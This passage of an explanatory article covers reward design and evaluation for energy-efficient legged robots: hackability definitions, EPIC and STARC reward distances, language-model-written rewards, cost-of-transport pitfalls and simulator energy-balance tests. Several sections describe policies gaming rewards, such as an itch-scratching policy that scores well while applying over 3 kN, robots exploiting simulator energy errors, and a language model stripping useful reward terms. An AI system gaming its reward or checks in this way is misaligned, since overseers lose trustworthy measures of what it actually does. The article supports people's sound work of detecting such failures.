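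Their example of a cleaning robot shows when leaving something out of the reward is harmless. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only two of them, it is unhackable for policies that only choose which rooms to clean. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters less than any single thing kept in. A power penalty that ignores winding heat is hard to defend by this rule.

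Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if no learner would find any of the policies it misranks. Almost every effort penalty in use is hackable in this sense, so designers can't use the label to choose between them.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a policy that already works reasonably well and a proxy that tracks the true objective under that policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), they define the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the starting policy. This definition is closer to what a robot's owner worries about, but it depends on the best policy under the proxy, which nobody knows before training. Scripts give only partial evidence about that policy. With the doubled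 power weight, falling outscores the 150 W walk, but a walk that used less than 112 W would outscore falling. Whether the reward is hackable by this definition may therefore depend on whether the robot can walk that efficiently.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

EPIC, a distance between rewards that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, ignores potential-based shaping and rescaling, since neither changes which policies are best. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

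R(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential-based term cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

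EPIC can miss the fault in the walking example. The reward versions with −0.1 and +0.1 differ by a constant, which the adjustment removes, so their distance is zero if the sample contains only upright robots. Yet in the table, that constant determines whether falling scores higher than standing. To detect the difference, the comparison has to include falls and treat the fallen robot as a state with zero reward.

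STARC, a later family of distances that Skalse helped develop, accounts for how the robot actually moves from state to state. One version adds γV(s′) − V(s) to each reward, where V is the expected return of some fixed policy under that reward. Adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V by exactly Φ, so the potential cancels here too. The distance between the rescaled rewards gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. For a robot with many joints, however, the designer has to estimate V.

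Both distances need a second reward for comparison. They are useful for checking whether a rewrite meant to be harmless is harmless, or for measuring how far a new version differs from the old one. They can't establish that the first reward was right, because the owner's true objective is usually not available as a formula to compare it with.

People can often rank behaviours even when they can't write that formula. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, and warns that the measure may mislead if the person's stated preferences are wrong. A simpler check for the table is to count how many pairs of behaviours each reward ranks as a person would. Most owners would rank walking above standing, and both above falling, which makes three pairs. The reward as written gets two right, the version with the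 doubled power weight gets none right, and the version with the bonus gets all three.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

Many designers train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again, rather than checking the reward before training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by this kind of trial and error.

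A reward tuned to one algorithm and its settings may overfit to them and work badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The learner's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They compared 5,196 rewards, each built from four numbers, while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. Some rewards did well in one setting and badly in another, and the rewards' rankings were largely uncorrelated between settings.

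They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of task. 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they chose, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, even in this simple world. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed at that moment, but the algorithm adds up scores over time. The constant −0.1 in the walking example is the same kind of mistake.

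A grid world can't show how often roboticists make these mistakes, but effort penalties offer a clear parallel. In the DoubleBee example, a goal reward of 1,000 discouraged lingering at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.995. A designer who had tuned that reward by watching training runs at 0.99 would have had no warning of this. Recalculating the scripted table with the new discount factor would reveal the change without any training.

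### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. A typical system gives the model a task description and often the simulator's code. The model writes several rewards as short programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward using the results.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these systems with equal training budgets. One, REvolve, did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. All four were simple choices, such as summarising the feedback given to the model or keeping the version of the policy that scored highest during training. Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the reward's weights instead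 of its structure.

Better scores did not reliably mean better behaviour. On HumanoidBench and on Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot helps a person, no system produced policies that were consistently both successful and natural. In the clearest case, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reward supplied with the task, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kN, enough to cause severe pain.

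Some systems use a model that interprets images to judge the robot's movement from video frames. The researchers suspect that such judges miss what people can't see either, such as contact force. Their two human raters agreed well with the benchmark scores on table-top manipulation (correlation 0.78) but poorly on HumanoidBench (0.26). Video doesn't show torque or motor current, so a model judging an effort penalty would also need those values.

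At least one system, CARD, screens its rewards before training. It keeps recordings of earlier attempts and checks whether a new reward ranks the successes above the failures. This is much like the scripted table, but with recordings instead of scripts. To catch a bad effort penalty, the recordings would need to include low-effort failures, such as a robot lying still, as well as energetic ones.

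In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for debugging rewards written by a language model. The system trains a policy briefly, checks for warning signs and reports them to the model, which can revise the reward up to three times. The main warning appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the robot succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. In one grid task, the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the model's reward included a bonus of 0.02 for every step forwards. The learner walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The loop check would have detected this problem without any training.

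On that task, the full method succeeded in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 58.3% for a reward written in one attempt and 2.3% for the original reward alone. On a harder grid task with a corridor, the full method succeeded in 86.7% of episodes, compared with 31.2% for one attempt. But much of the gain seems to come from warning the model about common faults in general. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a list of those faults and the success figures, but no specific diagnosis, success on the corridor task was 70.7%. With neither the list nor the diagnosis, it was 11.5%. They also compared three language models on both tasks, giving the one-attempt version the same general advice. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

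No test has shown that the method works for energy or effort penalties. The closest tests used two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose standard rewards combine forward speed with a penalty on control effort. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the success rate was always zero and the system reported reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

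Wang and colleagues replaced that warning with one based on whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but hardly improved performance. The average return on HalfCheetah was 2,215, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt. On Hopper it was 472, compared with 485. Training on Hopper for 60% longer with the standard reward reached 882. They reported only the return for these runners, so the tests don't show whether any of the rewards saved energy.

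## How can a trained policy be tested for real efficiency?

Even with a well-checked reward, a policy can lower its energy penalty without using less energy. Total reward won't show this, because it can rise from better task performance, a lower penalty, or both. Evaluators should log task success, each unweighted penalty in its own units, and at least one energy measure that wasn't used in training.

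Evaluations often lack an independent energy measure. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* measures efficiency by absolute joint work, which the training rewards already penalised, so the results show that the robot reduced a quantity it was trained to reduce. The researchers acknowledge that joint work excludes winding heat, gear losses and the power used by the motor electronics. Logging squared torque during the same test walks would show, without retraining, whether winding heat rose as joint work fell.

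### When cost of transport misleads

That study calculates cost of transport as

Σ |τq̇| Δt / (mgd),

where the sum runs over joints and time steps, m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the distance travelled. Dividing by distance makes walks of different lengths comparable, but it distorts comparisons when robots move slowly, miss the commanded speed or get stuck.

If a 33 kg robot uses 40 W to hold itself up and another 100 J for every metre it walks, its total cost of transport is 0.43 at 1 m/s and 1.54 at 0.1 m/s, although walking adds the same 100 J per metre at both speeds. The ratio is undefined when the robot stands still.

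The G1 researchers therefore excluded episodes in which the robot travelled less than 0.5 m, which is reasonable but can hide failures. For example, policy A completes ten 10 m walks at 150 J/m. Policy B completes eight at 130 J/m and gets stuck at the start of the other two, using 1,000 J each time. B looks 13% more efficient if the stuck attempts are excluded, but including their energy raises its average to 155 J/m, slightly worse than A's.

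A robot can also look efficient by walking more slowly than commanded. With the ordinary reward, the G1's cost of transport was 0.579 at a command of 2.0 m/s and 0.502 at 1.5 m/s. If it had walked at 1.5 m/s when commanded to walk at 2.0 m/s, its cost of transport would have been about 13% lower with no improvement in its gait.

In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) commanded the humanoid robot Digit to walk at 1 m/s. The manufacturer's controller averaged 0.74 m/s, while two learned controllers averaged 1.04 and 1.13 m/s. The manufacturer's controller used at least 33 J less per metre than either learned controller, but some of that difference may come from its lower speed.

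### Matching speeds and counting failures

To account for speed differences, the G1 researchers sorted episodes into bins by the robot's actual average speed. They used only speeds that every policy reached, averaged the cost within each bin, and weighted the bins equally.

The weighting matters because a policy can be more efficient at every speed and still have a worse overall average. Say policy A's energy use is 0.40 at low speed and 0.50 at high speed, while B's is 0.38 and 0.48. If A walks slowly in 80% of its episodes and B in only 20%, their raw averages are 0.42 and 0.46, so B looks worse. Weighting the two speeds equally gives 0.45 for A and 0.43 for B.

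In the G1 study, comparing policies at the same speed changed the measured savings. The saving from the gravity-tilt guidance in all-direction training fell from 4.7% to 3.75%, while the saving from the motion prior, the reward for moving like recorded people, rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. The raw averages for the motion prior came from different walking speeds, 0.86 to 1.00 m/s with the prior and about 1.23 m/s without it.

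The researchers also reported a stuck rate, the share of episodes in which the robot failed to make progress. On forward commands, it was 0.02% for the ordinary policy and 16% with the motion prior alone. They attribute the increase partly to slower acceleration. An owner might reject an 11.7% energy saving if the robot gets stuck in about one episode in six. Adding the guidance to the prior lowered the stuck rate to 4.6% and gave the lowest speed-matched cost of transport.

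The training runs behind those averages differed widely. With the motion prior alone, the stuck rate had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across three seeds. Testing one policy for 2,000 episodes measures that policy precisely, but it can't show what another training run would produce, so a claim about a training method should include the spread across seeds.

The researchers split each joint's work into positive and negative parts, then added up each part across the joints. At 2.0 m/s, about 88% of the saving from guidance came from reduced positive work. In steady walking on level ground, the difference between the two totals equals the energy lost to things like impacts and friction, assuming the simulator neither creates nor destroys energy. The published figures imply that this loss fell from about 67 to 53 J per metre at 1.0 m/s.

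### Testing the energy balance

An energy-balance test checks this assumption by accounting for all the energy in a stretch of simulated walking:

1. Record the robot at every physics step, not just when the policy acts.
2. Add up signed joint work, τq̇Δt, using the torque the simulator actually applied. Call this W_motor.
3. Add the work done by anything else that moves the robot, such as a shove or a treadmill. Call this W_ext.
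4. Calculate ΔE, the change in the robot's kinetic energy, gravitational energy and any energy stored in springs.
5. Add up the losses that the simulator models, such as joint friction and sliding feet. Call this D.

The residual is

R = W_motor + W_ext − ΔE − D.

The energy supplied to the robot, minus the energy it gained and its recorded losses, should be close to zero. If the result is negative, the robot gained or lost more energy than it was supplied, so the simulator created some. If it is positive, energy disappeared without a recorded cause, perhaps in an impact or through numerical error.

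If a 12 kg robot speeds up from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s over ten seconds and finishes 10 cm higher up a ramp, and someone gently pushes it on the way, the recorded energies might be as follows.

| Term | Contribution to the residual (J) |
|---|---|
| Signed work by the motors | +120.0 |
| Work done by the shove | +5.0 |
| Increase in kinetic energy | −4.5 |
| Increase in gravitational energy | −11.8 |
| Joint friction | −90.0 |
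| Sliding feet | −70.0 |
| Residual | −51.3 |

The simulator created at least 51 J. If the log leaves out impact losses, the true figure is higher, because those losses used energy too. To make the same movement on a real robot, the motors would have to supply that energy as well, for a total of at least 171 J of net work, so the simulated figure of 120 J is about 30% too low.

D should contain only genuine losses, such as friction force times sliding speed. If the designer calculates D from the total work done by contact forces, the energy created at a faulty contact enters as a negative loss, which brings the residual close to zero and hides the fault.

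To find the source of a negative residual, the designer can check each footstep separately. A stationary floor can't do net positive work on a foot between touchdown and lift-off. If the contact forces gave a foot more energy than they took from it, the contact model created the excess.

A residual also needs a reference level, which simple machines can provide. *Kamino* (2026) simulates a four-bar linkage with no friction or damping, so its energy should stay constant. At 1,000 steps a second, numerical errors generally drained energy from the linkage. But stiffer joint constraints in MJWarp, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, added energy, and a medium stiffness added the most, so the designer can't assume that a stiffer setting is more accurate.

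How small the residual must be depends on the claim. If one policy appears to use 5% less energy than another, a difference of 5% between their residuals could explain the whole saving.

### Halving the time step and changing the simulator

The next test is to run the same trained policy with a physics step half as long. The G1 simulation used 5 ms steps, with four steps per action, so the test would use 2.5 ms steps, with eight per action. The policy would still act every 20 ms, and its speed and energy per metre should barely change.

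Simulator errors usually change when the time step is halved. In the earlier example, a foot that sank 1 cm into the floor gained 2.5 J. With half the time step and the same downward speed, it sinks only 0.5 cm and gains about 0.6 J. For the mass that oscillated five times a second under the Euler method, halving the step cuts the energy growth in one second from a factor of 130 to a factor of about 12, which is still badly wrong.

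The test should cover every load and surface of interest, because a time step that works in one condition can fail in another. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) compared simulations of a pushed box and concluded that MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, needed a smaller time step to stay stable under some combinations of friction and force. An older comparison, cited in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), found that simulators run with time steps too large to be stable "effectively simulate a different physics model".

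A shorter time step won't remove an error in the contact model, so a second simulator is also useful. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) placed a can in a basket in 300 resting poses and gave two simulators the same shapes, masses and 4 ms time step. PhysX threw the can in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. This stress test began with the objects slightly overlapping, so it doesn't show how often a walking robot would meet the problem. The G1 study also used PhysX, though its contact settings may differ.

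Settings can matter as much as the choice of simulator. When the experimenters shortened MuJoCo's contact time constant from 20 to 8 ms, the share of thrown cans rose from 5% to 42%. In another simulator, Bullet, an object that started 20 mm inside another came out at 1.02 m/s with the default setting. With a more aggressive correction, it came out at 10.22 m/s, which gave it about 100 times the kinetic energy.

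Ideally, the two simulators should handle contact differently. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* places PhysX and Bullet in one family of contact models and MuJoCo in another. Agreement between PhysX and MuJoCo is therefore better evidence than agreement between PhysX and Bullet, which are more likely to share an error.

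A policy that falls in the second simulator may just be sensitive to small changes, so the fall alone doesn't show that it exploited the first simulator. It is more useful to compare, in both simulators, the energy use of a policy trained with an energy penalty and one trained without it. If the penalized policy uses less energy only in the simulator where it trained, the saving probably comes from a simulator error, but if it uses less in both, the saving probably doesn't.

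### Reading a weight sweep

Testing a single policy can't show how close a reward is to favouring useless behaviour. To find out, the designer retrains with several values of λ, each a few times larger than the last, and plots task return against energy. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* plots each seed as well as the average, so readers can see if one run failed.

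Perfectly trained policies would follow a simple rule. Let R₁ and C₁ be the task return and energy cost of the best policy at weight λ₁, and R₂ and C₂ those of the best policy at a larger weight λ₂. Since each policy is best under its own weight,

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ can't be larger than C₁. The first inequality then implies that R₂ can't be larger than R₁. As λ rises, both energy cost and task return should fall or stay level.

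If either quantity rises by more than the noise between seeds, at least one training run missed the best policy. The designer has to measure both quantities with the same definitions and discount factor as in training, because the rule may not hold for an undiscounted total or for battery energy.

Scoring every finished policy under every weight is another way to check each point in the sweep, and it takes little extra computation. If the policy trained at weight 0.01 scores higher under weight 0.1 than the policy trained at 0.1, then training at 0.1 failed to find the best policy. If it scores lower, the reward may favour the change in behaviour. This check could help explain why the dog crawled at 0.1 instead of running.

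A sudden change doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Consider three ways of moving:

| Behaviour | Task return | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 100 |
| Jog | 75 | 70 |
| Crawl | 40 | 20 |

Running scores highest until λ reaches 0.75, and crawling scores highest above that. At 0.75, running and crawling both score 25 and jogging scores 22.5. Jogging isn't best at any λ, even though an owner might well prefer it. Testing more values of λ would locate the switch more precisely but wouldn't produce a jog. To get one, the designer could set an energy budget or change the task reward.

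The penalty weight at which the policy switches from walking to standing can also depend on where training starts. To test this, the designer can take a walking policy trained at a lower weight and a standing policy trained at a higher one, then continue training both at the same weight in between. If one keeps walking and the other keeps standing, at least one is probably stuck in a local optimum.

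A plot of return and energy needs a description of each behaviour alongside it. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded Digit only for matching the commanded velocity and orientation, it moved by jumping with both feet. This satisfied the commands, so the task score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Body height, falls, step frequency and time spent standing are easy to log and would reveal most of the known failures.

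### Does the saving survive new conditions?

If a policy handles the physics of walking, it should stay efficient when the physics changes. One way to test this is to add a payload, make the floor more slippery or tilt it, and measure the energy used per metre. The result has to be compared with a fair reference, since carrying a load or climbing a slope takes more energy under any policy. On a 5° climb, the G1 uses an extra 28.5 J/m just to raise its weight.

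A policy retrained for the new condition provides that reference. If a quadruped normally uses 60 J/m but needs 84 J/m with a 3 kg payload, and a policy retrained with the payload uses 78 J/m at the same speed, then carrying the load probably accounts for 18 of the extra 24 J/m. The original policy uses 40% more energy per metre than it does without the payload, but only about 8% more than the retrained policy.

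The designer should also give the original policy the same amount of extra training in the original condition. If that alone lowers energy use by 8%, the gap came from unfinished training, not from a failure to handle the payload. Every comparison should match speeds, report how often the robot gets stuck, and use an energy measure that wasn't in the reward.

Tests should include conditions outside the training range. During training, the G1 researchers varied the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.0 and made the torso up to 1 kg lighter or 3 kg heavier. A 6 kg payload or a friction coefficient of 0.2 would therefore test how well the policy extrapolates, but a 2 kg payload would not, because it falls within the training range.

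Two papers from October 2026 come close to this kind of test, but they report stability and success rather than energy use, so their policies could still have wasted a lot of energy. In *DiffContact* (2026), a 45 kg quadruped trained with friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.0 walked on a surface coated with boric acid, where the measured coefficient was about 0.25. It sometimes slipped but recovered each time. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) tested simulated robots on 49 combinations of beam width and payload, including payloads outside the training range. A policy that estimated its own mass properties succeeded in 96.5% of attempts, compared with 97.8% for one that received the true values.

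### What can a probe of the network show?

Researchers can also look for physical information inside the policy. They freeze the trained network, record the activity in one of its layers, and fit a linear formula, called a linear probe, that predicts a physical quantity from that activity. They then test the probe on new data, usually scoring it with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

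In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a humanoid policy that climbs stairs without a camera. Probes on the last layer before the action predicted body velocity with an R² of 0.76, the slope ahead with 0.66 and a map of terrain height with 0.54. During training, a separate branch of the network had learned to reconstruct the robot's motion and the terrain. The probes predicted these reconstructions better than the true values, with R² of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.92. The layer therefore seems to contain the network's estimates of motion and terrain, including their errors.

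The errors were clearest when the robot first hit a stair. The true slope was about 0.3 radians, but the estimate at impact was 0.175. The estimate rose above 0.5 within half a second and moved back towards the true value after about a second, once a foot had found support on the first step. This is fairly good evidence that the network gathers information from successive contacts.

Pan and colleagues did not probe for mass or friction, but *Beyond Binary* (2026) probes a robot hand's ball-balancing policy for the ball's position, velocity and mass. It found velocity noticeably harder to predict than position. For walking robots, researchers more often train a network to estimate such quantities directly. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists several of these systems, including two that estimate payload mass and friction. Researchers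 can compare these estimates with the true values without a probe.

A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the policy uses it or even computed it. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) points out that a contact changes the gap between a joint's target angle and its actual angle, which the policy can already calculate from its inputs. A probe for contact might therefore work equally well on the raw sensor readings. A robot on stairs also holds its body differently from one on flat ground, so a probe for slope might just be detecting the robot's posture.

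To rule this out, researchers can run the same probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained network. To test whether the policy uses the information, they can alter the layer's activity to raise the probe's payload estimate by 3 kg, then see whether the joint commands change as they do under a real 3 kg payload. If the commands don't change, the policy probably doesn't act on that information.

Even a successful intervention would be weak evidence of efficiency, because a policy can respond to a payload and still carry it wastefully. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the network may store the information in a form that a linear formula can't extract. The retraining comparison tests efficiency more directly.

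### Measuring energy on the robot

The final test is on hardware. Battery power is current times voltage, and adding it up over a walk gives the total energy used, including by the computer and motor electronics and as heat. Measuring the robot separately while it stands still helps show how much of the total comes from walking. The tester should also alternate between policies, rather than test one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, because battery charge and motor temperature can change the result.

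Distance needs an independent measurement too. On the physical G1, the researchers estimated distance by replaying the recorded joint angles and body motion through a model of the robot. In simulation, this method recovered 91 to 100% of the true distance, depending on the policy and conditions. An error of up to 9% could account for the 4.5% saving they measured for forward walking without the motion prior, but not for the 16.3% saving with it. Their hardware results come from 38 walks covering 258 m in total.

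Van Marum and colleagues designed a benchmark that other laboratories could repeat with cheap equipment. It has five measures:

- how often a standing robot falls after a push of fixed force and duration
- how far its final heading is from the commanded one after turning on the spot
- how far it drifts while turning
- how closely its distance matches a commanded speed and time
- how much energy it uses per metre.

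A falling weight on a rope provided the push, and a magnet released the rope after a set time. For each push, the researchers made up to five attempts and stopped at the first fall to protect the robot. They also commanded the robot to walk at 1 m/s for ten seconds and measured the distance by hand.

The push test led directly to a better controller. Training had used pushes of up to 800 N lasting 0.02 seconds, an impulse of at most 16 N·s. The benchmark's strongest push was 214 N for half a second, or 107 N·s. The researchers then trained a new controller with longer pushes, and it passed every test.

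The energy test is weaker. Digit had no torque sensors or battery-current readings, so the researchers calculated mechanical work from estimated torques. Their formula is for signed work, though they describe the results as positive work. They suspect that the learned controllers used more energy because they made Digit stamp its feet in readiness for a push. The improved controller could have helped test this, but the robot broke before the researchers could measure that controller's speed or energy use, so it is unclear whether the extra stability required more energy.

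The nearest successor to the benchmark seems to be the test in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, also from Oregon State University. It measures a Unitree Go2's battery current while the robot stands for 20 seconds and while it walks 3.66 m at a commanded 0.5 m/s. It replaces only part of the benchmark because it omits the push and turning tests.

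With PEGrad, the robot drew 2.53 A when standing and 5.65 A when walking. The paper gives these figures in milliamps, but a few milliamps couldn't power a walking robot. Standing current was 45% of walking current, and a measure of joint work would leave out almost all of the energy used while standing.

When walking, PEGrad drew 19.7% less current than the comparison policy, which drew 7.04 A. The 1.39 A difference is encouraging but would benefit from more trials, since the reported spreads were 0.90 A for the comparison policy and 0.45 A for PEGrad. The test also compared current rather than energy per metre. If the PEGrad robot had walked at 0.4 m/s while the other kept to 0.5 m/s, both would have drawn about the same charge from the battery per metre.
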